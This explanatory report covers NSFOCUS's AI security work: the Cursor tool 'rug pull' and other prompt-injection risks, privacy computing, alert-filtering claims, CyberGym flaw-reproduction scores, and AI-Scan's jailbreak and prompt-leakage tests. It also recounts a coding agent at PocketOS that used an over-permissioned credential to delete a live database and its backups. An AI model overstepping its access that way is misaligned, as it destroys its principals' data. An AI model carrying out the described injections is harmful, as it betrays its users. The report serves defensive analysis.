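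NSFOCUS had described a very similar flaw in the code editor Cursor in 2025. Once a developer approved a tool's configuration, Cursor permanently tied that approval to its name. An attacker could then replace the harmless command behind that name with a malicious one, and Cursor would run it without new approval. Cursor's developers have since fixed the flaw.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its rankings of web security risks, has a simpler list for applications built on language models. Its 2025 edition ranks ten risks, with prompt injection first. The others include leaks of sensitive information, poisoned training data, compromised suppliers and "excessive agency", where a model has more power than its task requires. At least six of NSFOCUS's 14 additions involve planted instructions, which OWASP would mostly cover under prompt injection.

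The finer division is useful when the defences differ. To prevent a rug pull, software should ask for approval again whenever a tool changes. Instructions hidden in a tool's description from the start need a different defence, such as showing the user the whole description. But OWASP's ranking is a better guide to what to fix first. NSFOCUS promotes the matrix as a way to set priorities, yet its announcement doesn't give the likelihood or severity of any of the new risks.

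Several of the additions are also less original than the announcement suggests. OWASP's separate 2025 guide to threats against agents already included "cascading hallucination attacks" and the manipulation of an agent's goals.

### Sharing data without showing it

NSFOCUS's *Cutting-Edge Technologies Empowering Data Sharing and Computing Between Enterprises*, from January 2022, is the company's main explainer on privacy computing. The company starts from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but makes a significant mistake in claiming that the law doesn't restrict research on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The exemption is for anonymous data. Pseudonymised data generally still counts as personal if someone could use extra information to link the codes back to people.

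The explainer's simplest technique is k-anonymity, which blurs details such as age and address until at least k records look the same. A hospital might publish a table in which every patient shares an age range and district with at least four others. But if all five have the same disease, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the group learns the diagnosis. L-diversity fixes this by requiring at least L different diagnoses in each group. T-closeness keeps the mix of diagnoses in each group close to the mix in the whole table. NSFOCUS notes that each step improves privacy but makes the data less useful.

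Privacy computing does not require anyone to publish a data table. Suppose two banks want to train a shared model to detect fraudulent payments, but neither is allowed to show the other its customers' records.

In federated learning, two banks can train a model together without sharing their records. Each bank trains a copy on its own records and sends only the model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, to a server. The server averages the two sets and returns the result, and the banks repeat the process. The parameters can still reveal something about the records. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2023) identify this exchange of parameters as a possible source of leaks, and Xi, Fan and colleagues (2026) still list privacy and security threats to the method.

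With only two banks, averaging the parameters hides almost nothing from either bank. Suppose both banks have equal weight and the first sends 0.3 for one parameter. If the average is 0.5, the first bank can work out that the second sent 0.7. NSFOCUS recommends protecting the parameters with encryption, secure multi-party computation, or differential privacy, which adds random noise and makes the model somewhat less accurate.

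In **secure multi-party computation**, the banks split their numbers into random-looking pieces and compute on the pieces. Say the first bank had 120 fraud cases last month and the second had 80. The first splits 120 into 75 and 45 and sends the 45 to the second. The second splits 80 into 30 and 50 and sends the 50 to the first. The first bank then adds 75 and 50 to get 125, and the second adds 45 and 30 to get 75. These add up to 200, the correct total. A real system draws the pieces at random from a very large range, so that one piece alone reveals nothing about the original number.

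NSFOCUS explains that the parties learn nothing except the agreed result. This is a strong guarantee, but the result may be enough to work out another party's data. The first bank can subtract its own 120 cases from the total of 200 and learn that the other had 80. The banks would reveal less by computing only which of them had more cases. If they train the whole fraud model this way and reveal only the final version, neither sees the other's parameters during training, but this takes much more computation and communication.

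A related method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data that it can't read. For example, it can add an encrypted 120 to an encrypted 80 and get an encrypted 200. A company can use this to have a cloud provider do calculations without seeing the company's data. The IBM researcher Craig Gentry published the first complete scheme for arbitrary calculations in 2009, but it was slow and needed very large keys. Later schemes improved on it.

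NSFOCUS's explainer doesn't cover trusted hardware. With this method, both banks send encrypted records to a protected area of a processor, which decrypts them, trains the model and releases only the result. Before sending anything, each bank can check a signed statement from the chip about which program is running. Using trusted hardware is usually much faster than computing on encrypted data or on pieces of it. But the banks have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker who controls the rest of the machine may learn something from the program's timing or its pattern of memory use.

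Whichever method the two banks choose, each ends up with a trained model and can try to extract the other's records from it. The risk may be greater with language models, which can repeat parts of their training text. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks and defences for organisations that fine-tune a language model together.

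## What part has the laboratory had in NSFOCUS's models and products, and how well do they work?

NSFOCUS's known announcements about its security language model and the products built around it don't mention the Tianshu Laboratory. The closest link between the laboratory and a product is the web-attack detector from 2022. Intel wrote that Tianshu was working to combine such models with the rule-based engines in NSFOCUS's web protection products, and hoped to speed up their commercial use. Intel didn't name any product that contained the detector, so it may never have reached a customer.

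### From white papers to Fengyunwei

NSFOCUS issued three white papers on AI between 2020 and 2022. An article that Huanqiu labels as advertising presents them as the groundwork for Fengyunwei. The evidence that Tianshu was involved is strongest for the one on AI in security operations, presumably the AISecOps white paper. That paper has only the company's name on it, but XCon indirectly links it to Zhang Runzi.

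The next white paper, from late 2021, was about security knowledge graphs, which store facts about attackers, software flaws and defences as a network of linked points. NSFOCUS explained it in at least eight blog posts, all under the company's name. Xue Jianxin may have contributed, because about two weeks before the series began he published a post under his own name on turning a written threat report into a small graph of the attack, which software can look for in a computer's provenance graph. But the Tianyuan laboratory had also written about knowledge graphs that year, so the subject alone doesn't show that Tianshu was involved. The remaining white paper, on AI security analysis, is known only from Huanqiu, which names no author or laboratory.

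The security language model followed in 2023. China Daily's *NSFocus harnesses AI to bolster network security* (2023) quotes the company's chief technology officer, Ye Xiaohu, but doesn't mention the laboratory. Neither does NSFOCUS (2024), which announced an English white paper on the technology (SecLLM) and a product built on it (NSFGPT). NSFGPT appears to be the English name for the Fengyunwei model.

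In 2025 NSFOCUS paired Fengyunwei with DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese model, and added more than 20 agents for jobs such as spotting phishing emails, examining suspicious files and writing reports. Customers can link the agents into a workflow by dragging and dropping them. Huanqiu's article quotes three employees by name, all in product management or security operations, and again credits only the company.

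### How a general model becomes a security model

Building a language model from nothing is expensive, so a security company usually starts with a general one and adapts it:

1. **Further training.** The model learns from a large collection of security text, such as threat reports, code and logs.
2. **Fine-tuning.** It then practises particular tasks on worked examples, such as an alert paired with an analyst's verdict.
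3. **Retrieval.** When someone asks a question, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. This helps with software flaws that became public after the training ended.
4. **Tool use.** The model writes a request in a fixed format, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input.
5. **Agents.** The model repeats this cycle, choosing each step in light of the last result, until it finishes the job.

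NSFOCUS's *SecLLM* lists further training, fine-tuning and tool use among its seven key technologies. It also lists private deployment, which lets customers run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive logs in-house. Retrieval isn't on the list, although the company's promise of "rapid access to professional knowledge" may refer to it.

NSFOCUS discloses little about the model itself. Its overview of SecLLM doesn't say how many parameters the model has or which general model it was built on. Huanqiu reports that the training data contains on the order of 100 billion security samples, but a sample could be one line of a log or a whole report, so the amount of data is unclear.

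The company doesn't explain how Fengyunwei and DeepSeek divide the work either. The market research firm IDC describes one sensible arrangement, as summarised in AI云科技汇's *绿盟科技入选 IDC 24 项 AI 赋能安全技术路线图，12 项技术入围，居安全厂商首位* (2026). In this arrangement, a general model handles open-ended reasoning, a security model makes specialist judgements, and small, cheap models do frequent jobs such as sorting alerts.

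### The claimed cut in alerts

Wu Tianhao, who runs NSFOCUS's product group, said that security staff face tens or hundreds of thousands of raw alerts a day, and that Fengyunwei picks out about a hundred for them to read first. The company also reports that Fengyunwei removes more than 95% of alerts on average. These two claims must describe different steps, because removing 95% of 100,000 alerts leaves 5,000, while getting down to a hundred means setting aside 99.9%.

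Neither figure shows how many real attacks the software loses on the way. A program that kept a hundred alerts at random would achieve the same cut. NSFOCUS's other figures don't fill the gap:

- Its judgements on alerts are more than 90% accurate, which could hide many missed attacks if most alerts are harmless.
- It identifies attacks of 77 types with more than 95% accuracy. This may only measure whether it gives the right name to an attack that it has already noticed.
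- It handles more than 40% of incidents from start to finish without a person, which shows how much work it does and not how well.

Checking a sample of the discarded alerts by hand can easily miss real attacks. Suppose the software sets aside 95,000 alerts and 20 of them are real attacks. An analyst who rereads 1,000 of them at random has about an 80% chance of finding none of the 20. Staging known attacks and counting how many reach the shortlist would be more informative. NSFOCUS had the opportunity to do this when it used Fengyunwei in several attack-and-defence exercises, but it gives no such count. It has acknowledged on its blog that there is no common standard for judging methods of filtering alerts.

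### The CyberGym results

NSFOCUS has documented another system, NSFOCUS AI, much better. It reproduces known software flaws using language models from Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, so the published results don't measure Fengyunwei.

CyberGym is a test from the University of California, Berkeley, built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source projects. At Level 1, an agent receives a short description of a flaw and the source code that contains it, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A server then tries the input on the original program and on a repaired version. The agent passes only if the original crashes and the repaired version doesn't, because an input that crashes both has probably triggered a different bug.

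In NSFOCUS AI, ordinary programs manage each task, and the language model reads the code and proposes inputs. The system checks that each input matches the described flaw before submitting it. With Zhipu's GLM-5.2, NSFOCUS solved 1,411 of the tasks (93.63%), and with GLM-5.3 it solved 1,432 (95.02%). The whole gain came from triggering the right bug more often. Inputs that crashed both versions fell from 69 to 46, while tasks with no valid input rose from 27 to 29.

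Other companies have tested models from the same family, which gives a rough idea of how much NSFOCUS's workflow adds:

| Model | Who ran it, and how | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu, with a general coding agent | 68.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Tencent, with its own security workflow | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Tencent, with the same workflow | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | NSFOCUS | 93.63% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 84.5% |
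| GLM-5.3 | NSFOCUS | 95.02% |

The GLM-5.1 figures come from Tencent (2026), Tencent's GLM-5.2 score from its *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 score from Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NSFOCUS scored about 9 points higher than Tencent with GLM-5.2 and about 10.5 points higher than Zhipu with GLM-5.3, solving roughly two thirds of the tasks that Zhipu's run left unsolved. Some of this advantage may come from time and computing power. NSFOCUS allows up to four and a half hours per task. Its system records the cost of each task, but the company hasn't published the total.

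Most of the score still depends on the model. *CyberGym*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that even the best combinations of agent and model at first solved only about 20% of the tasks. NSFOCUS started with GLM-5.2, a strong model that its rivals could also use. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged it probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at its release.

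Switching to GLM-5.3 added only 1.39 points, but there was little room left to improve. GLM-5.3 is also closely related to GLM-5.2. Zhipu made it purely by fine-tuning the older model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### Where the ranking stands

NSFOCUS announced, without giving a date, that its score of 95.02% was first in the world. The claim is hard to fit into the known sequence of leaders. In mid-August 2026, *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (江, 2026) listed the Chinese security company Sangfor first with 93.1% and Fudan University second with 91.2%. By 28 August the security company TrendAI had reached 97%, and its press release, *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), gave the previous leader's score as 93.2%. NSFOCUS may have led briefly between those dates, or it may mean a particular round of the ranking.

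Either way, it soon lost the lead. On 11 September Ant Group took first place with 98.5%, according to 钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*. Later that month, 快科技's *中国模型首登CyberGym榜首！阿里自研AI安全模型实现“小强”突破* (2026) reported that a security model from Alibaba had also taken first place, with 88.9%. Models were presumably ranked separately, since complete systems had already scored much higher. A score like Alibaba's would help in judging Fengyunwei, but no CyberGym score for NSFOCUS's own model is known.

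Small differences between the top scores are probably weak evidence of a difference in skill. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the test, partly because some remaining tasks have descriptions that don't match the actual flaw or repair. Price may be a more useful comparison. Fudan's team used one inexpensive DeepSeek model and spent less than 5,000 yuan on model calls for the entire test.

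Level 1 also leaves out the hardest part of the job, finding a flaw that nobody has described. Some evidence suggests that NSFOCUS can do this. Zhipu keeps a public register of flaws found by its partners, and noze's *GLM-5.3* counted 205 from NSFOCUS among 2,436 entries on 18 August. But only 53 of the 2,436 entries were public by then, so outsiders could not check most of them.

NSFOCUS credits its red team, the staff who attack systems to test them, with the expertise behind NSFOCUS AI. The announcement of the 95.02% score also credits an "Intelligent Offensive & Defensive Team". Neither account mentions Tianshu.

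### Products that protect AI

NSFOCUS sells its products for securing AI mainly under the name Qingfengwei (清风卫). AI-Scan, its tool for testing language models, tries seven types of what NSFOCUS calls adversarial attack:

| Type | What the test looks for |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Plausible answers that are false or irrelevant |
| Meta-prompt leakage | The model reveals its operator's hidden instructions |
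| Jailbreak | The model breaks its rules and produces banned content |
| Role escape | An assistant abandons its assigned job, such as customer service |
| Application vulnerability | Flaws in the surrounding software let an attacker run code or take over a user's session |
| Function abuse | The model helps with harmful work, such as phishing emails |
| Model inversion | Repeated questions reveal training data |

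Some of these can happen without an attacker, since a model can hallucinate in reply to an ordinary question. The list also suits chatbots better than agents, because none of the seven specifically covers indirect prompt injection, a serious danger for agents.

In October 2025 NSFOCUS said that AI-Scan had more than 100,000 test cases and could produce a report in under 30 minutes. Running them all in that time would require about 56 tests a second, so a typical scan probably uses only some of them. The company doesn't report how many weaknesses the tool misses. A good result would show only that the model withstood prepared attacks, and a real attacker can adapt to the model's answers.

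A companion product, AI-UTM, filters the inputs and outputs of a deployed model. It checks text against more than 300,000 sensitive words and uses NSFGPT, the company's security model, to judge the meaning. Anyone trying to get past the filter could also target NSFGPT.

NSFOCUS added two products for agents on 12 October 2026, according to 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Tianyuan Zhiheng (天元智衡) is a red-team agent that attacks an AI application before launch to find its weaknesses. Qingfengwei AI-DR protects agents after launch. NSFOCUS's Tianyuan laboratory may have built Tianyuan Zhiheng, given the shared name, but 金融界 does not credit any laboratory.

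The site illustrates the need for products like AI-DR with an accident at PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026, a coding agent there used a credential with excessive permissions to delete the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. No person could have stepped in that quickly, so such a product has to block the command before it runs. The article, which AI generated from third-party data, includes no test of whether AI-DR can do this.

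### Market research and revenue

In October 2026 IDC named NSFOCUS as a recommended vendor for 12 of 24 technologies that use AI for security, more than any other security company. A very favourable article about NSFOCUS by AI云科技汇 notes that IDC was placing technologies on an adoption curve, not scoring products. The listing is therefore evidence of a wide range of products, but not of how well they detect attacks. Some of the technologies are also far from mature, such as AI-driven active defence, one of the 12, which IDC rates as high-risk and expects to take four or five years to develop.

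NSFOCUS was more modest with investors, telling them that its AI security business was still at an early stage, brought in a small share of revenue (it gave no percentage) and would not materially affect current results. It said this in a notice about unusual trading, which was triggered when its share price outperformed the market by a total of 30.36 percentage points on 1 and 2 December 2026. The notice was reported in 金融界's *绿盟科技两日收盘涨幅偏离值累计30.36%，公告称AI安全业务尚处起步阶段* (2026).

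A company has good reason to be cautious in such a notice, and 钛媒体 reported that NSFOCUS's rival Venustech used almost the same words a day later. The statement is still better evidence of sales than a product launch. It also fits the size of the market. IDC expects China's AI security market to grow by more than 50% a year for five years and reach 34 billion yuan in 2030, which implies a market of less than about 4.5 billion yuan in 2025.

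NSFOCUS has built Fengyunwei into a monitoring service that covers more than 2,000 companies, and it may count the income from that service elsewhere, so low revenue doesn't necessarily mean that few customers use the technology.
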